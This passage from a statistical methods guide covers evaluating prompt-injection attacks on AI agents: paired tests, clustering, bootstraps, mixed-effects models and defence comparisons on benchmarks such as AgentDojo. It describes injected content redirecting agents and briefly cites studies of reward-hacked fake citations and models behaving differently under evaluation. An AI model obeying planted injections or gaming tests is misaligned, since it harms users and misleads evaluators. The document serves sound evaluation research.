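Thirty pairs have more than a billion patterns, so software usually samples them. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing model evaluations, lists every pattern for up to 12 items and draws random ones beyond that. If k of m random patterns give a total at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

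The added ones count the real labelling, so the p-value can never be zero. If the attack does nothing, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its total is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 totals and has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ranking highest. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal proof.

Computing the p-value as k/m instead of (k+1)/(m+1) makes the test too lenient, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 random patterns and a cut-off of 5%, k/m gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, while the corrected formula gives 1/21, or 4.8%. With 1,000 patterns the uncorrected rate is only 5.1%, but even this small excess can matter a great deal across many tests. In their example, when a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero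 by luck, and no correction for multiple comparisons can remove them. The corrected formula is slightly too strict when few patterns exist, because the random draws repeat themselves, so an evaluator with few pairs would do better to go through every pattern.

The exact p-value for the web agent's 450 pairs is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a test using 9,999 random patterns would almost certainly give 0.0001, the smallest value possible with that many patterns. A reader who sees 0.0001 therefore needs to know how many patterns the evaluator drew. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks a similar limit in its bootstrap results with "0*" when none of 5,000 draws fell in the tail.

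### Pass-or-fail scores, graded scores and lopsided effects

With one pass-or-fail pair per task, every difference is 1, 0 or −1. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the sign-flip test amounts to tossing one fair coin for each discordant pair. This makes it identical to the exact McNemar test, and the earlier split of nine losses and two gains gives p = 0.065 either way. It is also just as conservative. In simulations from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, by Fagerland and colleagues, the exact test's false-alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs.

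Graded scores let the test use the size of each change. In the eight-task example, counting only directions gives seven losses and one gain, for which the exact McNemar p-value is 18/256 = 0.070. The sign-flip test gives a lower p-value, 0.023, because the one gain was small. Converting the grades to pass or fail would lose even more information, since a report that drops from 95 to 60 may pass both times.

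But graded scores also make the test unreliable for the weaker hypothesis of no average effect. Suppose an attack raises the score by 10 points on nine tasks in ten and lowers it by 90 points on the tenth, so its average effect is zero. A sample of ten tasks has a 35% chance of containing none of the badly affected ones. All ten differences are then 10-point gains, and p = 2/1,024 = 0.002. An evaluator who reads this as an average improvement will raise a false alarm in 35% of such experiments. The low p-value is correct evidence that the attack affects scores, but the sample is missing the rare large losses that offset the gains. With 100 tasks, the false-alarm rate falls to about 7%. Single pass-or-fail pairs avoid this problem because a loss and a gain are always the same size.

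The same lopsided pattern can arise when the attack has no effect. Suppose the evaluator averages hundreds of clean runs of each task but makes only one attacked run. On a task that the agent passes 90% of the time, the clean average is about 0.9 and the attacked score is 1 or 0, so the difference is a gain of about 0.1 nine times in ten and a loss of about 0.9 otherwise. An average and a single run are not exchangeable, so a permutation test cannot validly swap their labels. The evaluator can fix this by making equal numbers of clean and attacked runs of each task.

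### Six tasks with five seeds each

Suppose an evaluator runs six tasks under five seeds each, with and without an attack, and scores every run as pass or fail.

| Task | Losses | Gains | Net losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **7** |

Pooling the 30 pairs gives b = 8 and c = 1. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine coin tosses, 20 split at least this unevenly, so p = 0.039.

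The alternative is to flip whole tasks, so that one coin toss decides whether all five differences on a task change sign. A net total of at least 7 in either direction requires the totals for tasks 1, 2 and 3 to have the same sign, and at most one of tasks 4 and 6 to have the opposite sign. That happens in 12 of the 64 patterns, so p = 0.19.

Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. If the attack has no effect on any task, the three losses on task 1 are independent chance events, and the evaluator may flip each pair separately. The pooled p-value of 0.039 is therefore valid evidence that the attack affected at least one of these six tasks. A claim about tasks in general needs the whole-task test, because tasks may respond differently to the attack. If task 1 is unusually easy to disrupt, its three losses amount to one observation rather than three, and another sample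 of six might contain no task like it.

If an evaluator runs a single task under 20 seeds and the attack breaks it every time, the pooled p-value is about 0.000002. The attack certainly breaks that task, but the experiment tested no others, so it cannot show how much the attack would reduce the model's performance across tasks.

Flipping whole tasks limits how small the p-value can be. If K tasks have a net change other than zero, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/2ᴷ:

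| Tasks with a net change | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

In the example, task 5 had no net change, so the whole-task test could not have reached a p-value of 0.05 however badly the other five tasks had gone. Running more seeds can turn a tie into a small loss or gain, but with six tasks the p-value can never fall below 0.031.

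The pooled test also depends on the repeats being independent. Five runs under the same seed on a fully deterministic server are identical, so pooling them would count one loss five times. Giving every task the same seed makes the tasks' results dependent on each other, as described earlier, and even whole-task flipping does not account for this.

Hashmi and colleagues compare successive versions of their web agent task by task. They count how many of a task's three runs passed, then class the task as improved, unchanged or worse. The error bars on their main results are standard deviations across the three seeds. In the running example, completion dropped by 24.7, 20.0 and 26.7 points under the three seeds. That spread shows how much the drop might change if the same 150 tasks ran again, but not if 150 new tasks were used.

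### Clustered standard errors

An interval for the average effect has to allow for the same repetition. The simplest method is to average the differences within each task and apply the ordinary paired formula to the task averages. When tasks have different numbers of runs, or the shared element is something else, such as a passage or an injected text, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of pairs that share something. With d for each pair's difference, d̄ for their mean and n for the number of pairs, the formula is

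SE = √[ Σ over clusters ( Σ within cluster (d − d̄) )² ] / n

The inner sum adds the deviations in each cluster before squaring. If pairs in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

In the six-task example, the mean difference is 7/30, or 23.3 percentage points. At that rate, the five pairs in a task would have a net loss of 1.17. The six task clusters deviate from this by 1.83, 0.83, 0.83, −0.17, −1.17 and −2.17. The squared deviations sum to 10.83, so the standard error is √10.83/30, or 11.0 points. Treating the 30 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 9.0 points.

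Even a standard error of 11.0 points is too small with so few clusters. Multiplying by √(6/5) corrects the bias and gives 12.0 points, the same value the ordinary formula gives for the six task averages. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the spread is estimated from only six independent units. The correct multiplier, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, is 2.57. With both corrections, the 95% interval runs from −8 to 54 points, whereas the uncorrected interval runs from 2 to 45 and appears to rule out zero.

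The adjustment can be large in real evaluations. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, but only 10% larger on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for a single model's score. The adjustment may be smaller for a paired difference, because pairing already removes cluster effects that are the same in both runs. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated runs of the same task, but much of this shared variation would cancel in a comparison of clean and attacked runs.

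### McNemar's test for clusters

Durkalski and colleagues adapted McNemar's test to clusters. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used their version because each patient and relative answered several questions, so the answers from one family were not independent. With bₖ losses and cₖ gains among the nₖ pairs in cluster k, the statistic is

χ² = [ Σ (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ ]² / Σ [ (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ ]²

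With one pair per cluster, this reduces to McNemar's original formula. For the six tasks it is 49/19 = 2.58, which gives p = 0.11, compared with 49/9 = 5.44 and p = 0.020 for the pooled pairs. The denominator is the variance of the sum in the numerator if a coin flip set each cluster's sign, so the clustered test is a normal approximation to the exact test that flips the signs of whole tasks. With only six tasks the approximation is rough, giving p = 0.11 when the exact value is 0.19. Dividing by nₖ gives every cluster equal weight, so a task with twenty runs counts no more than a task with two.

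The web agent's net losses on each task can't be worked out from the published totals, but the totals are enough to limit how much clustering could matter. With three pairs in every cluster, clustering can at most triple the variance, which happens only if all three seeds always give the same difference. In that worst case, the standard error rises from 2.6 to 4.5 points, the interval for the 23.8-point drop widens to between 15 and 33 points, and the p-value rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about one in a million. The drop is far too large for the repeated seeds to explain. Hashmi and colleagues released the full records of the runs, so an analyst could calculate the actual effect of clustering.

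The fifty tasks that are close variants of eight parents make a bigger difference. An attack that disrupts one variant will probably disrupt the others from the same parent, so each family should count as one cluster. In the extreme case where the families are equal in size and every pair within a family changes by the same amount, the standard error would be roughly 7 to 8 points, depending on whether the 150 tasks include the parents. The interval would still exclude zero, but it would be about three times as wide as if all 450 pairs were treated as independent.

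### One clean run and several attackers

Evaluators often save money by comparing one clean run with several attacked runs. Across seven versions of their agent, Hashmi and colleagues matched each clean run with one run against each of three attackers, so their 9,449 pairs use 3,150 clean runs. If the agent fails a clean run by bad luck, that failure appears in three pairs.

Suppose rerunning a task gives each score a variance of v, and the evaluator averages the effect over three attackers that share one clean score. The attacked scores contribute v/3 to the variance of the average and the clean score contributes v, for a total of 4v/3. Treating the three pairs as independent gives 2v/3, half the true variance due to rerun noise. With K attackers, the true variance is (K + 1)/2 times the figure that assumes independence.

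Each attacker's runs still form ordinary pairs with the clean runs, so McNemar's test works as usual. To compare two attackers, the evaluator can pair their attacked runs directly, because the shared clean run cancels out when one drop is subtracted from the other. To test whether any of the three attackers has an effect, the evaluator can shuffle the "clean" label among the four runs of each task and seed, which are exchangeable if no attacker has an effect. Cochran's Q is the standard test of this kind for pass-or-fail results under more than two conditions. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* used it to compare five language models on the same 100 orthodontic items, then compared pairs of models using McNemar tests with the Holm correction.

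Clustering by task also accounts for the reused clean runs, because pairs that share a clean run also share a task. The 9,449 pairs form at most 150 clusters.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and watching how much the result varies. In its clustered form, the evaluator:

1. draws as many tasks as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all;
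2. brings along every pair belonging to each task drawn;
3. calculates the average difference;
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The method suits quantities with no convenient formula, such as the difference between two agents' drops in completion. *ClawsBench* resampled tasks, and *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* did the same, keeping all matched conditions for each task together. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) instead resampled injection targets, keeping each target's paired outcomes together. It compared attack success on AgentDojo between agents with a fresh history and agents with a long accumulated one. For GPT-4.1, the long history raised attack success by 27.9 points, with an interval from 23.6 to 32.0.

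A bootstrap only resamples the observed results. Claude Sonnet 5 had no successful attacks under either condition in that experiment, so every resample gave a difference of zero. *When Consent Outlives Context* rightly does not present this as a zero-width interval.

The clustered bootstrap is also unreliable with few clusters. Resampling the six tasks in the earlier example reproduces the standard error of 11.0 points, without the correction that raises it to 12.0. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 answers to each item, but only 20 items. In one test, on harmful answers, a large-sample formula gave p = 0.025 and a clustered bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The paper kept 0.025 as its main figure, on the grounds that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples and that the higher value came from a few resamples with almost no harmful answers. That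 explanation is plausible, but with 20 items and a rare outcome, neither p-value strongly supports the effect.

### Benchmarks that cross tasks with injections

Clustering by task is not enough when tasks also share injections. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo by combining each user task with every attacker goal (“injection task”) in the same suite. The first version had 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, used version 1.2.1, which has 949. All the added cases are in the Workspace suite, which now has 560. That implies 14 injection tasks if the suite still has 40 user tasks.

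| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks, first version | Cases, first version | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** | **949** |

A clean run has no injection, so one pass through the benchmark produces only 97 clean runs. Matching them with 949 attacked runs uses each Workspace clean run 14 times. It also compares one clean run with the average of many attacked ones, which rules out an exact sign-flip test on the task averages. Making a new clean run for every attacked run avoids both problems but requires 852 more runs.

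Studies commonly analyse AgentDojo cases as if they were independent. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, uses the number of cases as its sample size. For one standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reports a success rate of 23.6% with an interval from 21.0% to 26.4%. This interval is probably too wide for a rerun of the same 949 cases, because the attack almost always succeeds on some cases and almost never on others, and the results of such cases vary little between reruns. It is probably too narrow for generalising to new tasks and new attacker goals, because the cases share only 97 user tasks and about 35 injection tasks.

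*ASPI* resamples its 728 AgentDojo-based cases individually. Its exact McNemar p-values are valid for the hypothesis that the change of setting affects no case, provided the runs are independent. Its largest gaps, such as the rise in attack success from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, would probably hold up in a clustered analysis. Its shifts of 2.3 to 5.0 points for Gemini models, when the same tool-based attack arrives during clarification, are much weaker evidence about new tasks and goals.

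### Resampling tasks and injections together

*Decision Hijacking* used a method that allows for both kinds of sharing. It tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions, on every combination of 30 attacker goals and 17 user contexts, which makes 510 cases. Its intervals come from a two-way bootstrap:

1. Draw 30 attacker goals with replacement.
2. Separately draw 17 user contexts with replacement.
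3. Fill a new 30-by-17 table with the case for each drawn goal and context. A goal drawn twice and a context drawn three times put their shared case in the table six times.
4. Keep all the conditions of each case together, and calculate the average difference between them.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed this method for data such as film ratings, where customers and films overlap in the same way. Let σ²_G be the variance between goals, σ²_U the variance between user contexts, and σ²_E the variance left over in individual cases. For a full 30-by-17 table, the variance of the average is

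σ²_G/30 + σ²_U/17 + σ²_E/510

Resampling the 510 cases one at a time divides all three parts by 510, so it captures only a seventeenth of the uncertainty due to goals and a thirtieth of the uncertainty due to contexts. By Owen's approximation, the two-way bootstrap overstates the goal part by about 12% and the context part by about 7%, and triples the leftover part. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exactly right for crossed data, but this one is conservative. When leftover noise dominates, its interval can be up to 1.7 times too wide. Owen notes that subtracting twice the one-at-a-time variance would remove the excess, though the result can be negative.

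*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to three or more crossed factors, such as goals, contexts and models. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap is valid in large samples, which here means many goals and many contexts. A mixed-effects model can also represent the same structure with random effects.

The choice of method changes what we can conclude from *Decision Hijacking*. The original attack succeeded in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). Treating the cases as independent gives an interval from 0.9% to 3.3%, while the two-way bootstrap gives 0.0% to 6.3%. After the attacker had optimised its text, 18 cases succeeded, and the bootstrap interval was 0.0% to 10.0%. Of these, 14 involved a single attacker goal, an emergency dispatch, and the other four shared a single user context. The interval reaches zero because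 about 13% of resamples include neither that goal nor that context and so contain no successes. These attacks clearly can succeed, but 18 successes from essentially one goal and one context give little idea of how often attacks with other goals would succeed.

The effect on Jev's probabilities was less concentrated. Optimisation raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen action by 3.5 percentage points, with a two-way interval from 1.9 to 5.7. In another comparison, the study averaged over the 17 contexts and treated each goal as one unit. Introducing the malicious text as "directly related" material instead of "related" raised this probability for all 30 goals, by about half a percentage point on average. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives p = 2/2³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the smallest value possible with 30 units.

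For AgentDojo, a two-way bootstrap should resample user tasks and injection tasks separately within each suite, because the benchmark never pairs user tasks from one suite with injection tasks from another. The Slack suite has only five injection tasks, which is too few for any of these methods to give a reliable interval for new attacker goals in that suite alone.

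## Mixed-effects models

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo cross tasks with injections, and a study may also include several models, attackers and defences. Paired tests handle these comparisons one at a time. A mixed-effects model describes every run with one equation. Some effects in it are fixed, such as the average effect of the attack, and others vary randomly between tasks or injected texts. The evaluator can use it to answer more questions from the same data, but has to assume a distribution for the random variation, and the usual p-values are accurate only in large samples.

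### The terms of the model

The model works with odds, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. The odds of a pass are p/(1 − p), so a task that the agent passes 75% of the time has odds of 3 and log odds of ln 3, or 1.1. For a run of task i with injected text j, the model is

log odds of a pass = β₀ + uᵢ + A × (β₁ + vᵢ + wⱼ)

where A is 1 in an attacked run and 0 in a clean run. The table adds up the terms for an invented task in which the agent has to pay an invoice and the attacker has planted a fake notice in the supplier's email.

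| Term | Meaning | Value | Log odds so far | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | An average task with no attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| uᵢ | This task is easier than average | +1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| β₁ | The average effect of the attack | −1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| vᵢ | The attack does less damage on this task | +0.7 | 1.2 | 77% |
| wⱼ | This notice is unusually effective | −1.2 | 0.0 | 50% |

The agent passes this task 88% of the time in clean runs and 50% of the time against this notice. The β terms are the same for every task. The other three are random effects: uᵢ is the task's random intercept, vᵢ its random attack effect, and wⱼ the random effect of the text. In the model, each random effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates that curve's standard deviation. The task and text effects are "crossed", like the tasks and injections in AgentDojo. In lme4,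 a widely used package for the R language, the formula is `pass ~ attack + (1 + attack | task) + (0 + attack | injection)`.

The standard deviation of vᵢ measures how much the attack's effect varies by task, which a McNemar test can't show. If the average effect is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the attack leaves about 7% of tasks unharmed or improved. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it harms practically every task.

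### Incomplete and unbalanced data

Large attack studies rarely have results for every combination of model, task and attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, has 26,220 undefended attack runs from 19 models, but individual tasks have between 314 and 742 runs from 12 to 19 models. If the most vulnerable models are missing from a task, its average attack success rate will look too low. A mixed-effects model estimates the effects of models and tasks together, so it can adjust for which models attempted each task. This adjustment can't fully correct for missing runs that depend on the attack. In *INFUSE*, coverage depends partly on whether a task exposes the injection points an attack needs, so the mixed-effects model should also include attack type.

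*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to jailbreak attempts. The data contain 20,812 of the planned 22,500 attack-and-response pairs because some target models failed to respond. The mixed-effects model uses four properties of the attackers' instructions to predict whether each attack succeeded, with random intercepts for the risk domain, the source template and the target model.

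The mixed model can also estimate the attack's effect on individual tasks more sensibly than raw counts do. If a task has three clean passes and three attacked failures, its raw drop is 100 percentage points. The mixed model pulls this estimate towards the average for all tasks, because six runs are weak evidence for such an extreme effect. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that evaluators consider mixed-effects models. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy", matching the earlier distinction between tested tasks and tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks.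 Mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they needed more assumptions.

Keller and colleagues also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both simple-table questions and logical-fallacy questions. On the table questions, their results varied more between questions but less between repeated runs of the same question. An attack study should use more tasks to address variation between tasks, and more runs of each task to address inconsistency on the same task.

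### Recovering the paired standard error

A mixed model that includes the right terms contains the paired analysis as a special case. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows this for a simpler model, which adds up effects on the score itself instead of the log odds:

score = overall mean + effect of the model tested + effect of the question + noise

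With two models, using this equation to test for a difference between them is equivalent to the paired t-test, because the question's effect appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The same equivalence holds for an attack study if "clean or attacked" replaces "model tested".

With more than two conditions, a single overall test limits false alarms. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs of models at the 5% level without correction produced at least one false alarm in 19.2% of simulations. The overall test produced a false alarm in 5.2%. Pairwise tests produced at least one in 4.2% after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests.

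Mandujano Reyes then compared six open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. In paired tests, 5 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and 3 after it.

| Analysis | Standard error of a difference between models |
|---|---|
| Mixed model with subject effects only | 0.0157 |
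| Mixed model with subject and question effects | 0.0130 |
| Paired test | 0.0128 |

The first mixed model left out the question effects and so lost most of the benefit of pairing. An evaluator who includes a random intercept for each AgentDojo suite but not for each task would make the same mistake. The full mixed model confirmed two of the three corrected differences. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033, so its significance depended on which of two reasonable methods the analyst chose.

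Mandujano Reyes also derives Miller's clustered standard error from a random intercept for each cluster, assuming that all questions in a cluster are equally correlated. This works for a single model's average score, but in a comparison the cluster's intercept cancels along with the question's, so the mixed-effects model assumes that the differences within a cluster are uncorrelated. If an attack does more damage in some clusters than in others, the mixed-effects model also needs a random attack effect for each cluster.

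### Two odds ratios from the same runs

McNemar's test also has a counterpart among logistic models. On a task with a clean pass rate of p and an attacked pass rate of q, a loss has probability p(1 − q) and a gain has probability q(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)]

which is the odds ratio for that task, the clean odds of a pass divided by the attacked odds. If this ratio is the same on every task, then b/c estimates it, whatever mix of easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. The method is called conditional logistic regression. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the discordant pairs, and McNemar's test checks whether the ratio differs from 1.

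For the web agent facing Adv v1, b/c is 134/27, or about 5.0. The overall pass totals give a lower ratio of about 2.9, which is the clean odds of 337/113 divided by the attacked odds of 230/220.

Both figures are correct, but the conditional ratio (5.0 for the web agent) describes the change on a given task, while the marginal ratio (2.9) describes the change in the benchmark's overall pass rate. They differ because averaging probabilities over easy and hard tasks pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1, even when the attack has the same odds ratio on every task. In the first section's invented example, half the tasks had pass rates of 90% clean and 70% attacked, and the other half had 30% and 10%. The odds ratio is 3.9 in each half, but the overall pass rate falls from 60% to 40%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

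The drop in percentage points doesn't have this problem, since it is 20 points overall and in each half of the example. Readers also tend to misinterpret odds ratios. The web agent's failure rate roughly doubled under attack, from 25.1% to 48.9%, but a reader could take the odds ratio of 5.0 to mean that it was five times as likely to fail. An evaluator who reports an odds ratio should therefore also report the drop in percentage points, which is 23.8 here.

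An ordinary logistic regression with a separate fixed intercept for every pair gives the square of b/c, which is 24.6 here, because it estimates each intercept from only two runs. Conditional regression avoids this by removing the intercepts, and a mixed model avoids it by estimating their spread.

### From log odds back to percentage points

To get a drop in percentage points from a mixed model, the evaluator predicts each task's chance of passing with and without the attack, then averages the differences. Setting the random effects to zero instead gives the result for a typical task, which can be far from the average. In the web agent's clean runs, for example, 95 of the 150 tasks passed under all three seeds, 22 failed under all three and 33 had mixed results. A model with a random intercept with mean 2.9 and standard deviation 4 predicts exactly these counts. Under this model, the agent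 passes a typical task 95% of the time, but its average pass rate is 75%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measured how much language models help beginners with biology questions, avoided this error by drawing many random effects from the fitted distribution, converting each result to a probability and averaging the probabilities.

The same calculation suggests that Adv v1 does not affect every task equally. If the attack divided the odds by 5.0 on every task, the model would predict a completion rate of about 62% under attack, but the actual rate was 51%. Dividing the odds by about 16 would give the right completion rate, but would produce 16 losses for every gain instead of five. No single odds ratio fits both figures, so the effect probably varies between tasks or between the messages that the attacker writes. When it varies, b/c is a weighted average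 that gives most weight to tasks where gains are likely, and usually little to tasks that the agent almost always passes.

### Testing whether a defence works

A defence can raise completion under attack simply by making the agent better at its tasks. Hashmi and colleagues first trained their web agent on clean tasks only. After one round of this training, completion against the three attackers had risen from 48.1% to 54.7%, although the agent had never seen an injection. To find out whether a defence reduces the damage done by an attack, the evaluator needs clean and attacked runs both with and without the defence. Leaving out the random effects, the model is

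log odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁A + β₂D + β₃AD

where D is 1 if the defence is on. Here β₁ is the attack's effect on the undefended agent, β₂ is the defence's effect on clean runs, and β₃, the interaction, is the amount by which the defence changes the attack's effect. In percentage points, the interaction is the drop without the defence minus the drop with it.

Comparing two p-values can't replace this test. Suppose an attack causes nine losses and one gain without a defence (p = 0.021) and seven losses and two gains with one (p = 0.18). Only the first result is significant, but the net losses are eight and five, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

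The paired counts published for Adv v1 allow a direct test of whether the attack does less damage to the fully trained web agent than to the base agent. The trained agent's completion rate was 11.8 points higher under attack, but it was also 6.4 points higher on clean runs. The attack lowered completion by 23.8 points for the base agent and 18.4 points for the trained agent, a difference of 5.3 points (approximate 95% interval −1.7 to 12.4). The ratio of losses to gains fell from 5.0 to 3.9, and the first ratio divided by the second is 1.3 (interval 0.7 to 2.3). Both intervals treat the pairs as independent. Training clearly produced an agent that completes more tasks under attack, but these data do not establish that Adv v1 does less damage to it.

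An interaction can also appear on one scale and not on the other. The table shows the web agent's results, averaged over all three trained attackers, alongside results from *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark that tests injections that tamper with the user's task. "Spotlight" is one of the prompt-based defences it evaluates.

| Agent | Clean | Attacked | Drop (points) | Overall odds ratio |
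|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, base | 74.9% | 48.1% | 26.8 | 3.2 |
| Web agent, fully trained | 81.3% | 57.5% | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no defence | 94.4% | 79.5% | 14.9 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Spotlight | 97.8% | 82.2% | 15.6 | 9.5 |

Training reduced the web agent's drop by 3 points but left the odds ratio unchanged. Spotlight barely changed DeepSeek's drop but more than doubled the odds ratio, which would make the defence look harmful. Odds are very sensitive to small changes in the pass rate near 100%. The two clean rates correspond to 85 and 88 passes out of 90, so the larger odds ratio comes mainly from three extra clean passes. Percentage points are the better scale for most deployment decisions, and the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

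The defence also needs to be compared with a control that gets the same number of attempts. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents corrupted tool results, which lowered task success by 26 to 39 points. They instructed some agents to verify the results in a second pass and gave others a second pass without those instructions. When only the first tool result was corrupted, a second pass helped even without the instructions. Comparing verification with a single attempt would therefore have credited the instructions with some of the benefit of trying again.

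Interactions also matter when a study covers many models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) analysed 6,830 attacks on 13 models, with injections entering through two entry points. It tested whether a logistic regression fit better when the effect of the entry point could differ by model. The test statistic was 1,036.4, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The regression had no term for individual user tasks, so it treated attacks that shared a task as independent, but the statistic is so large that the result would probably hold in a clustered analysis. A single average effect for each entry point would have hidden that the more dangerous entry point differs between models.

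Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a single drop, because the random errors of two drops add together. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, predicted that post-training would increase invented citations most on the questions where inventing them was most tempting. The main experiment, which used 900 questions and twelve versions of open models, found no interaction, but it had only 73% power to detect the predicted one.

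A non-significant interaction therefore does not show that a defence is useless. An equivalence test can show that any effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used such tests in a study of planted web content, with a random intercept for each search topic. The tests ruled out changes of more than twofold in the odds of success for three factors, including the choice of model and the tone of the prompt, but did not necessarily rule out smaller changes.

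### When the model can't be fitted reliably

A standard deviation is hard to estimate from a handful of tasks or texts. Even if an evaluator could measure the effects of five injected texts perfectly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 times for 30 texts. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) estimated how much the effect of prompt length varies between language models and found very little variation, but it had only five models and treated the result as descriptive. An evaluator with five injected texts can instead give each one a fixed effect and limit the conclusions to those five.

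Software sometimes estimates that a random effect has a variance of zero, which is called a singular fit. This often means only that the data are too sparse to distinguish real variation from noise. Mandujano Reyes had this problem in an early version of a simulation, where the fitted model showed no clustering even though the simulated data contained it. If the random attack effect has an estimated variance of zero, the standard error of the average effect shrinks as though the attack affected every task equally. The evaluator can check the result against a clustered standard error or a bootstrap over tasks, which don't depend on that estimate.

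**Failure to converge.** The fitting algorithm may also stop before it reaches the best estimate. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared agent programs on 132 tasks, reported that its interaction models failed lme4's strict convergence check. It described the remaining error as small enough to use the results, and gave its size. Refitting with a different algorithm is a simple further check.

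*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* set rules for failed fits. For continuous outcomes, it tried several algorithms, then removed the random treatment effect, and finally switched to an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors. In an attack study, going straight to the clustered regression would be safer, because a model without the random attack effect may fit easily but give a standard error that is too small.

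**Cells where every run passes or fails.** In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Spotlight passed 100% of clean tasks and 93.2% of attacked ones. The clean odds are infinite, so a logistic model has no finite estimate of the attack's effect. The software may report an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error, and a p-value near 1. The 6.8-point drop is still meaningful. The paired odds ratio is also infinite when there are losses but no gains, though with six losses the exact interval still has a lower limit of 1.2. Individual tasks that always pass or always fail are less of a problem, because a random intercept can accommodate them as long as other tasks vary.

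A model with a random intercept but no random attack effect lets tasks differ in difficulty and assumes that the attack changes the log odds by the same amount on each. Adding seeds then appears to make the estimate of the average effect more and more precise. Suppose the attack's effect on the log odds has a standard deviation of 1 across tasks and the evaluator tests 20 tasks. For a claim about tasks in general, the standard error can't fall below 1/√20, or 0.22, however many seeds the evaluator uses. A correct 95% interval for the odds ratio therefore extends at least from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

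*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used only random intercepts. If the effect of an instruction varies between target models or templates, the paper's intervals are too narrow to support claims about new models or templates.

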